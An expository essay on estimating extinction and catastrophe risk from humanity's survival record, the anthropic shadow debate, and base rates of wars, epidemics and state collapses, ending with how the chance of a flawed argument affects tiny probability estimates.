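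To turn this into a bound, one picks a cut-off for how improbable the record may be and solves for μ. A cut-off of one in a million gives

e^(−μ × 200,000) = 10⁻⁶, so μ = 13.8 ÷ 200,000 = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵

which is about 1 in 14,000 a year. A cut-off of one in ten gives 2.3 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the true rate is below 1 in 14,000 and modestly confident that it is below 1 in 87,000.

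Only the product of μ and t matters, so a record ten times as long makes the bound ten times as tight:

| Starting point | Length of record | Yearly bound, cut-off one in ten | Yearly bound, cut-off one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Human fossil from Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
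| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bottom row needs the most care. Several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years, so the row describes the survival of a line of descent, which is more likely than the survival of any one species.

An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7% over a century. A risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.1%, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01%. These are upper bounds, so the real risk could be far lower.

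"One in a million" is the probability of such a long record if the rate is 1 in 14,000. This differs from the probability that the rate is that high, which also depends on what one believed before looking at the fossils. Thomas (2024) notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone who began with a strong belief in high rates could still hold it afterwards.

Suppose that only two rates are possible, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 100 million. The record is about ten times as probable under the lower rate. Someone who started at even odds should now be 91% sure of the lower rate, but someone who started 99% sure of the higher rate should still be 91% sure of the higher rate. The starting belief matters much less for the stricter bound. If the higher rate were 1 in 14,000, someone who started 99% sure of it would now give it a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

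### Dangers old and new

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. If the rate has varied, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. But a danger that appeared last century hardly affects an average over 200,000 years.

Humanity's long survival should therefore not reassure us about new technology. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If they had carried a 1% chance of extinction each year, we would still have had a 45% chance of surviving this long. With t = 80 and a cut-off of one in ten, the formula only rules out risks above about 3% a year.

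Some dangers are partly natural, such as a new disease that arises without human help and then spreads by air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still find the bound somewhat useful for these. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the most optimistic bound.

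Natural history can be evidence about the risk from a technology when the same process also occurs in nature. For example, physicists have considered whether collisions in a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, and cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) start from an estimate, based on astronomical evidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most once per billion years. An earlier safety report suggested that natural collisions would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion. The physicist Adrian Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that the factor is only ten on the report's most cautious assumptions.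 He also disputed the billion-year estimate.

The opposite mistake is to treat a low natural risk as proof that human-made risk is high. A lower natural risk makes the human-made share of the total larger, but we can't infer from it how large the human-made risk is. If the chance of extinction each year is 1 in a million from natural causes and 1 in 100,000 from technology, technology is ten times as dangerous, but the risk from it is still small.

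Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater, but they give separate evidence for this and admit that this part of their case relies far more on speculation. They start from President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. If 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most conservative bound. Kennedy's odds are an elicited probability, and the 0.1% is a supposition. The calculation also concerns an unusually dangerous year. It shows that human-made risk could easily exceed the natural bound, but doesn't establish that it does.

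### The anthropic shadow

The argument so far does not account for an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises when evidence can be seen only where observers exist to see it. If humanity had gone extinct, nobody would have been left to find the record.

Tegmark and Bostrom argue that we cannot safely infer from the Earth's long history that such catastrophes are rare. Even if catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped so far. They say survival alone therefore does not seem to rule out such a rate.

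Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence that our own survival does not guarantee. If stray black holes often swallowed planets, we might expect some of our neighbours to be missing, yet all the planets from Mercury to Neptune are still there. This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light, because we couldn't see it before it killed us. For vacuum decay they use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, before their region was destroyed. From this they conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the limit is one catastrophe per billion years.

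Kent objected that a planet's date of formation is usually irrelevant. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, and at a constant rate of impacts, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting 4 billion years as one that formed early. The inference requires a danger that also stops planets from forming. Vacuum decay would, so the objection weakens the general claim about catastrophes much more than it weakens the vacuum decay case, which the number comes from.

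Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the bias its name and a simple model, which Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had described earlier. During some stretch of the past, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Given that we exist, the probability of an eruption in our past is

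P(eruption, given that we exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1 in 11. The real probability, 0.5, is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They expect the bias only for dangers that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, and whose frequency is uncertain and estimated mainly from records on Earth. Asteroid estimates now depend mostly on telescopes, so the bias would affect them less. As a possible illustration, they plot Earth's craters by size and age, and the plot shows no large, recent craters. This is weak evidence, because giant impacts are so rare that a short recent period would probably contain none even without the bias.

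### Four models of how observers arise

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound against this objection. They added a second quantity, S, the time from the origin of the species until its members can study their own past. Reaching that point might take language, writing or science. If T is the lifespan of the species, the original calculation used the probability that T exceeds 200,000 years. The corrected one uses the probability that T exceeds 200,000 years *given that T exceeds S*, so it counts only species that last long enough to produce observers. The result depends on how observers arise:

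| Model | Effect on the bound of 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|
| One chance event, equally likely every year | Loosens to 1 in 12,000 at most |
| One chance event that becomes likelier with time | Limited, unless early observers are almost impossible |
| Several chance events in sequence | Limited, unless early observers are almost impossible |
| A fixed waiting time | Fails if the wait is close to 200,000 years |

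With a single chance event, the looser bound of 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 50,000 at worst. The correction stays small even if observers normally take millions of years to appear, because high extinction rates leave time only for early observers. Suppose observers take a million years on average to appear, but species typically die out after a thousand. Nearly all species then die out without producing observers, and the few exceptions produce them after about a thousand years. Those observers would find a record of about a thousand years. A record of 200,000 years would still be extremely unlikely, so it is evidence against a high extinction rate.

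If intelligence always takes exactly 190,000 years to mature, there are no earlier observers, and every observer will find at least that much history, whatever the extinction rate. Only the last 10,000 years are then evidence about the rate, and the strict bound on it weakens from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 720.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid schedule implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving the wait would be about 1 in 200 million. They argue that anyone who accepts something that unlikely should also allow some chance that observers appear unusually fast. The chance-based models can approximate a fixed wait only with extreme settings. The version with several events has to include about sixteen in a row, which gives observers less than a 0.02% chance of appearing within the first 100,000 years.

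They also cite archaeological evidence against a strict timetable. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years earlier. Making art is very different from dating fossils, so this is only indirect evidence about when science could have begun.

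### Thomas's case that there is no bias

Thomas thinks no correction is needed. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even though we could not easily have had other evidence.

His argument starts with a coin. Jacob flips it many times to estimate its chance of landing heads. His dog sometimes barks at heads, with a known probability, but on this occasion it stays silent throughout. Jacob can ignore the dog. Its silence does suggest that there were few heads, but he has already counted them. An eruption corresponds to heads, and a fatal eruption corresponds to a bark. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period, q is the chance of surviving one and k is the number of eruptions in the record, then

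P(k eruptions, none fatal) = P(k eruptions) × q^k

The last factor does not contain p, so it cannot favour one value of p over another.

Both calculations are correct, although this result seems to contradict the factor of 5.5. Suppose that humanity has survived 11 periods with a single eruption, that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that p is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

- Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about 3.9 times as probable if p is 1 in 2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
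- Survival itself is about 281 times as probable if p is 1 in 11.
- Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by 281 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1. Eleven flips of an ordinary coin with one head would favour it by exactly the same amount.

Thomas argues that believers in the anthropic shadow neglect the evidence from survival itself. He compares them to a doctor who looks at a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

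The coin example still differs from the eruption case because a bark doesn't kill Jacob, whereas an eruption could kill the observer. Thomas therefore imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She studies the Earth's record and estimates the eruption rate as she would estimate the bias of a coin. Jack, on Earth, knows all the same facts. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more probable at one eruption rate than at another, so Jack can trust the record if Jill can.

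The same reasoning applies to the four models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the existence of observers as given, but a species' survival for long enough to produce observers is already evidence of a low extinction rate. Thomas instead calculates the probability of everything we know, which is that observers have appeared by now and the species is still alive. This probability equals the original e^(−μt) multiplied by a factor that does not depend on μ. The correction therefore disappears in all four models, including the one with a fixed waiting time.

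### Replies to Thomas's argument

A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that we should treat our existence as certain, because we could never have observed the alternative. Russian roulette makes this hard to accept. Suppose one gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But people who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive both about 1 time in 1,000.

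A better reply appeals to other planets. If the universe contains enormous numbers of inhabited worlds, some will survive at almost any rate of catastrophe, so it is no surprise that survivors exist. Thomas compares this to a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. The researcher learns little from this, but would have learned a great deal if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock 2025) argues more generally that the problem arises whenever we are unsure how a sample was selected, whether or not observers are involved.

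Whether our planet resembles the centenarians or the young people depends on which observers we treat ourselves as drawn from. We get the full anthropic shadow only if we reason as if we were drawn at random from observers at exactly our stage of history, on all planets. If we also include observers at earlier stages, finding ourselves late is again evidence of safety, because most observers on dangerous planets live early. The effect behind the doomsday argument remains, but it is a separate reason for pessimism. Thomas accepts that his conclusion depends on a disputed principle about when to match one's beliefs to known chances. He thinks it would be odd if our ordinary reasoning about a coin depended on how many people would exist because of the flip.

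Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the shadow on other grounds. He accepts that we are more likely to find ourselves in a universe where more planets survive, but argues that all habitable planets share some baseline level of danger. That may be true, but without separate evidence that the baseline is high, this amounts to assuming a high rate before looking at the record. He also says that qualified observers appeared only about 50 years ago, but the four models depend on whether they *could* have appeared much earlier.

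Even on Turchin's view, natural catastrophes probably won't wipe us out for millions of years. He worries more that a long run of luck has left the Earth fragile, like an overinflated balloon, so that a small human disturbance could set off an overdue disaster. His main example is runaway global warming. His worry only applies to dangers that build up towards a threshold, since a planet that has been lucky with asteroids is no more likely to be hit next year. The survival bound also wouldn't cover a disaster that humans trigger, whoever is right about the anthropic shadow.

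Thomas's argument seems to be the stronger one if we consider only a single planet. The case of many planets is less settled, but the 2019 bound would change little unless observers were very unlikely to arise early.

### Evidence from other species

Other species provide a check that depends less on this dispute, because we can see their extinctions in the fossil record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. The median species on the human branch of the family tree lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossils. The mammal rate and these lifespans both imply an annual extinction risk well below the bound of 1 in 87,000. Even on a generous count, mass extinctions have occurred only about once every 30 million years.

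Most supervolcanic eruptions probably wouldn't cause human extinction. One recent estimate has eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happening every 17,000 years, which is more often than the bound of 1 in 87,000 would allow if each of them caused extinction. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it. Some researchers think the human population nearly collapsed at the time, but most other great apes show no sign of a collapse. If humans had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, we would expect more damage among species whose survival wasn't necessary for us to be here.

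This check also fails for events that would sterilise the whole planet. They would have killed the other species along with us, so we cannot use those species' fossils to estimate how often such events happen. The evidence has to come from other planets and stars, as Tegmark and Bostrom proposed, or from the argument that our own survival is evidence after all.

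## Estimating rates from past wars, pandemics and collapses

For wars, epidemics and fallen states, researchers don't have to argue from survival alone, because historians have recorded hundreds of each. Five questions help to decide whether a base rate taken from these records is a fair guide to the future:

1. Who counted, and what did they accept as an event?
2. What did they leave out?
3. How many of the cases are independent of each other?
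4. Has the rate been stable?
5. Does the future event belong in the same class as the past ones?

It is best to ask them in this order, since a change in record-keeping can look exactly like a change in the rate.

### What counts as a war

The standard list of wars between states comes from the Correlates of War project and includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyzes the 95 wars on that list that began between 1823 and 2003. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) compiles 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. This second list includes civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao, and it counts civilian deaths, so the two lists give quite different rates for "war".

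Both the standard list of wars and the longer one have gaps. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, describes a rival to the standard list that he and two colleagues built with a threshold of 500 deaths. It includes several wars after 1945 that the standard list lacks, such as one between Tunisia and France in 1961 and one between Indonesia and Malaysia later that decade. Leaving them out could exaggerate a decline in war after 1945. The longer list has no wars among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived, because no records of them survive. Most of its conflicts fall in the last 500 years, which Cirillo and Taleb attribute mainly to better reporting.

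The death tolls are also uncertain. Historians usually attribute 13 million deaths to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, but that figure relies on a tax census, and rebellions reduce the number of tax collectors, so many survivors may have gone uncounted. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be a tenth of that figure.

Lists of past wars don't always divide them into independent events. Historians group two centuries of campaigns under "Mongol invasions", which turns many wars into one enormous one. Cutting long conflicts into 25-year pieces would help, but the choice of 25 years is arbitrary. The two world wars count as two cases, although the second grew partly out of the first.

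### Eighty years without a nuclear attack

In the 80 complete years from 1946 to 2025, nobody used a nuclear weapon in war. The observed frequency is 0 in 80, and a forecaster who took it literally would conclude that nuclear war is impossible. *Laplace's rule* avoids this by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without. For k events in n years, it estimates the chance of an event next year as

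(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) = 1 ÷ 82, or about 1.2%

The rule follows from assuming, before looking at the record, that every yearly probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Such a starting assumption is called a *prior*. Another common one, the *Jeffreys prior*, puts more weight on values near 0 and 100%. This in effect adds half an event and half a non-event to the record, so the estimate becomes 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6%.

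A third approach needs no prior and works like the survival bound. With a cut-off of 5%, solving (1 − p)^80 = 0.05 for the yearly probability p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.7%.

All three calculations use the same evidence. The twofold gap between the first two comes entirely from the prior, and a gap remains over longer periods. Laplace's assumption implies a 55% chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next 100 years, and the Jeffreys prior implies 33%. Compounding 1.2% a year for a century would give 71%, but that treats the rate as known, whereas a long period without an attack would be a reason to lower it. Neither prior uses any information about nuclear weapons, so someone with good reasons to think that deterrence works, or that it doesn't, should use a different one.

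The starting date matters just as much. Counting from 1945, nuclear attacks occurred in one year out of 81, so Laplace's rule gives 2 ÷ 83, or 2.4% a year. Leaving 1945 out halves the estimate. One can argue for doing so because the United States attacked a country that could not retaliate in kind, but that is a judgement about the reference class.

Near misses provide evidence about the rate of a disaster even when the count of past cases is zero. Beard and colleagues describe risk analyst Gordon Woo's method of counterfactual analysis, in which an analyst reviews past events that nearly became disasters and considers how else they could have turned out. Woo has collected examples from shipping, aviation and terrorism. For nuclear war, the analyst would list the crises and false alarms since 1945, estimate the probability that each could have ended in an attack, and add up these probabilities.

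The probabilities assigned to near misses are easy to add up but hard to justify. Kennedy's odds for the Cuban Missile Crisis, spread over 80 years, would contribute 0.4% to 0.6% a year. A historian who thinks the real chance was 1 in 100 would add only about 0.01%. When an officer correctly dismisses a false alarm, some people see a narrow escape and others see a safeguard that worked. Authors may also consider how readers will react. Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four steps that begin with a Cuba-type crisis, and according to Beard and colleagues he openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. A near-miss estimate therefore combines historical inference (the crises happened) with elicited probabilities (how close they came), and the two need separate lines in the record.

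### Why averages from short records mislead

Suppose that 99 out of 100 wars kill 10,000 people each and one kills 50 million. The true average is about 510,000 deaths per war. A historian's record of only 20 wars has an 82% chance of including none of the largest ones, and the average would then be 10,000, about fifty times too low. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when very large events are rare but still common enough to account for most of the total.

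Clauset illustrates this by imagining a United States where people's heights vary the way war deaths do, but the average height is the same as now. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as giraffes, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might well conclude that Americans were shrinking.

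For real wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, his fitted curve has the form

P(a war kills more than x people) ∝ x^(−0.53)

On this curve, wars ten times as deadly are about 30% as common. This is a *power law*, and its exponent is so small that the mathematical average death toll is infinite. In practice, the average across recorded wars never stabilizes, however many are included.

The true average death toll of a war must be finite, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore fitted a curve that stops at the size of the world population. After scaling every conflict to today's population and keeping those above 145,000 deaths, they found an average of 17.7 million deaths in the record and 36.9 million under the curve. To test for missing data, they removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and the tail stayed very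 heavy in more than 99% of the trials. The real gaps, such as the Americas before 1492, aren't random, however. The higher average is a model result, even though its inputs are historical. The deadliest conflict on their list killed 19% of humanity, so some of the 36.9 million comes from the part of the curve beyond any recorded conflict.

### The dispute over whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence have declined. For war, his main evidence is the "Long Peace", the near absence of wars among great powers and developed countries since 1945. Statistical critics ask whether a peace like this could have happened by chance.

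Part of the disagreement is about how to account for population. Pinker measures deaths as a share of the world's population. If the An Lushan rebellion did kill 13 million people, that share is equivalent to about 390 million deaths today, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War. In absolute numbers, the Second World War killed more than five times as many people as the rebellion. Clauset objects to scaling by world population because it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen worse. He would like to adjust for population more realistically, but nobody has yet worked out how.

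Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts killing at least 10 million people came 133 years apart on average, or 52 years when death tolls are scaled to today's population. If such wars start at random at a constant rate, the chance of a 70-year stretch without one is 59% using the 133-year average and 26% using the 52-year average. A forum post, *No peace in our time?*, makes the fair point that the unscaled gaps don't account for population growth and so make the peace look less surprising than it is. But even at 26%, the peace is far from proof that the rate of such wars has changed.

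Clauset ran a more formal test. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625:

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. In 62% of them, a 64-year stretch had five or fewer large wars. A run as violent as 1914–1939 appeared in 11%. Large wars would have to continue at the post-war pace for about another hundred years before the difference from the earlier pace became statistically significant.

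Twenty-four large wars in 181 years is about 8.5 per 64 years. At that constant rate, any particular 64-year stretch would have five or fewer about 15% of the time. Clauset's 62% is higher partly because he counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the simulated history. That is the right test if people noticed the peace first and chose its starting date afterwards, but it is too lenient if they had reasons in advance to expect a change in 1945.

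Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, claims to have such reasons. He was replying to an earlier essay by Taleb, but his answer also applies to the later work. He argues that conquest of territory has nearly vanished, that conscription and military spending as a share of the economy have fallen, and that developed countries no longer plan for war with each other. Scholars pointed out many of these changes decades ago, so they weren't picked afterward to explain a lucky run. He also says that the Long Peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast, and that war can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive.

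The political scientist Bear Braumoeller sided with the critics in *Only the Dead* (2019). As Reiter summarises it, the global frequency of interstate war has neither risen nor fallen since 1816, apart from peaceful areas such as Western Europe. Braumoeller also found that the typical rate at which states began conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half, a result quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). He told Popular Science, in *Is War Really In Decline?*, that it would take another 70 to 75 years without a world war to be confident that the rate of such wars had changed.

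Some newer analyses support Pinker. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) finds a date at which the pattern of battle deaths changed. It then makes the estimate more precise using data on how often writers used words such as "anti-war", on the admittedly strong assumption that both series changed at the same moment. *Pi-Change* (2026) also reports support for a long peace, using a method that its designers set in advance to look for changes around 1914 and 1939.

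The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Pinker's claim is about great powers and developed countries, while Clauset tests all wars between states. Clauset suggests that more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset fewer in Europe, and he accepts that 95 wars are too few to rule out a moderate change. The statistics therefore show only that the record is compatible with a constant rate, not that the rate is constant. Pinker's evidence about conscription and conquest is a good reason to suspect a real change among rich countries, but it doesn't provide a rate for the world as a whole.

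Whether the rate of large wars has fallen since 1945 may matter less for existential risk than the intensity of the debate suggests. Assuming a constant rate, Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. If the rate has halved since 1945, the chance is about 25%, which is still high.

A short trend can reverse within a few years. Reiter wrote in 2020 that the world had gone seventeen years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, and wondered whether Pinker's vision was only arriving late. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. Uppsala counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so most of the eight would not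 qualify as wars on the older lists. Neither the eight conflicts nor the seventeen years without a war can prove a lasting change in the rate of war.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Epidemics provide a larger sample. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) analysed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. To keep the cases independent, they merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time. They left out ongoing epidemics, such as HIV, and those that vaccines or treatments ended, which in practice meant everything after 1945. The death toll is unknown for 105 of the 395, and they treated these epidemics as small based on historical accounts.

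Marani and colleagues measured the *intensity* of epidemics, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world population. The most intense on record is the influenza of 1918–1920, which killed about 5.7 people per thousand each year. The intensities fit a single heavy-tailed curve, on which an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as common. But the number of epidemics starting each year varied ninefold, so they kept the curve fixed and let the number vary. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had an average recurrence time of 91 years at the time, but 400 years at the rate of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019. If new diseases emerge three times as often in future, as some research on environmental change suggests they might, the recurrence time falls from 400 years to 127. A standard method that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years for every period.

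Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic with COVID-19's recorded intensity in 2021 would return about every 59 years. Because lockdowns and other measures prevented many deaths, they also estimated the intensity without those measures by multiplying the recorded figure by eight, the top of the range in modelling for some countries. This gave their headline result of one such epidemic every 209 years, or a 38% chance in a lifetime of 100 years. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* instead gives 38% as the chance that a person born in 2000 would have seen a pandemic like COVID-19 "by now". The 38% figure is therefore ambiguous without the epidemic and period it refers to.

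Future pandemics may not belong in this class. The curve describes epidemics that medicine did not stop, so it might overstate the risk today. But Beard and colleagues report David Manheim's view that air travel, crowded megacities and factory farming could make the present risk higher than the historical rate. He also thinks that selection effects leave the link between past patterns and present risk very uncertain. Engineered pathogens fall outside the class, since none of the 395 epidemics came from a laboratory.

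The curve becomes much less reliable when researchers extend it beyond recorded events. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would now occur more than once every 12,000 years on average, if a vaccine takes one year to arrive. To kill more than half of humanity within a year, a disease would have to be roughly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. The estimated rate is about the same as the strict upper bound on the extinction rate inferred from humanity's long survival, though a pandemic that kills most people would not necessarily cause extinction.

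In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal took a power law that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to an attack that kills everyone. He got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, a figure he advises nobody to take seriously. The attacks cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the line bends down very slightly, the answer drops by a factor of 1,000 or more, and we can't tell from the data whether it bends.

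### How long states last

Collapsed states are harder to define than wars. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis to states. Medical researchers use this method to study how the risk of death changes with age. For each age, the analyst calculates what share of the states that lasted that long ended soon afterwards. If states don't age, this share stays the same, and a 200-year-old state is no more likely to end next year than a 20-year-old one. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that their risk of ending did not change with age.

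Scheffer and colleagues studied a larger sample of 324 premodern states and found that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They found the same pattern in a second database, Seshat, with 291 polities. They suggest that states lose resilience over time, perhaps through growing inequality, environmental damage or the greed of their elites.

The main sample comes from the MOROS dataset, which co-author Luke Kemp describes in detail in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). Kemp and an assistant combined older lists of empires, an encyclopedia and other sources, including Seshat. MOROS and Seshat therefore overlap, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be. Kemp and his assistant left out 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, including the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation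 and Rapa Nui, so the dataset omits some of the most famous collapses.

The definition of an end matters more for existential risk. The dates mark any major change in a state's form or rulers, so one entry may record the destruction of a society and another a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Kemp hopes to separate the two in future versions. Until then, the curve shows how long regimes last, not how often societies collapse.

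Young states may also look safe because states that lasted only a few years are the most likely to be missing from encyclopedias. Leaving them out lowers the apparent risk at young ages. *Cliopatria*, a newer database, confirms that most large polities have lasted only a few centuries, but its duration figures include only those that survived at least 50 years, so they can't show how many failed sooner.

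### From regional collapses to a global one

Kemp takes the argument much further in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). His "Goliaths" are societies in which a few people dominate the rest, and he thinks inequality and exploitation weaken them until a shock makes them collapse. He thinks today's states form a single global Goliath. He expects its collapse to be worse than earlier ones, because elites would fight over it with nuclear weapons and because most people now depend on distant suppliers and could not go back to farming.

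According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), Kemp and colleagues argue in an article that instability in a superpower such as the United States could set off a domino effect across borders. They cite the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and COVID-19 as cases in which interconnection amplified a shock. In a University of Exeter announcement, Scheffer makes the more modest claim that modern societies can't expect to be immune to what destabilised earlier ones.

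The steps deserve different labels:

| Step | Label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Premodern states became more likely to end during their first two centuries | Historical inference | Mixed definitions of an end; missing short-lived states |
| They did so because inequality and extraction weakened them | Speculation, with some supporting cases | The survival curve fits many other causes |
| The same causes weaken modern states | Analogy | Modern states differ in wealth, medicine and administration |
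| One major state's fall would bring down the others | Speculation, based on smaller shocks | No modern case |
| The world would not recover | Speculation | No case of any kind |

The fourth step has one suggestive precedent, the collapse of the network of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean over several decades around 1177 BC. But one regional case isn't enough to estimate a rate. The two modern examples could equally support the opposite conclusion, since both shocks spread around the world and neither brought down a major state. Connections between countries can also help them recover from a shock. A country whose harvest fails can import grain, which a Bronze Age kingdom could do only on a small scale.

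The last step needs the most support, and most of the historical evidence is against it. After many collapses, people went on farming, and some were better off without rulers who had taxed them heavily. Kemp accepts this about the past but argues that nuclear weapons and dependence on global supply have removed the conditions that made those recoveries possible. He may well be right, but if so, past collapses no longer belong in the same reference class as a future one, and their frequency can't be used to estimate its probability.

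## Testing a result that comes from a model

Researchers can model a possible catastrophe and calculate its probability even when no past cases resemble it, which Kemp believes is true of a global collapse today. The result depends on their assumptions, so it may be badly wrong even if every calculation is correct.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt this number. It is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, so it leaves out the chance that the argument contains an unnoticed mistake.

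Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

where ¬ means "not". The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. With | for "given", this turns the equation into

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

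The report supplies only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. Adding one in a million to a risk of 10% makes no practical difference. Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake is more likely to have made a near-zero estimate too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher.

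One way to estimate the chance that a paper is flawed is to look at retractions. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted, but estimates from a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. But physics may have fewer errors than medicine, and a flawed paper can still reach the right conclusion.

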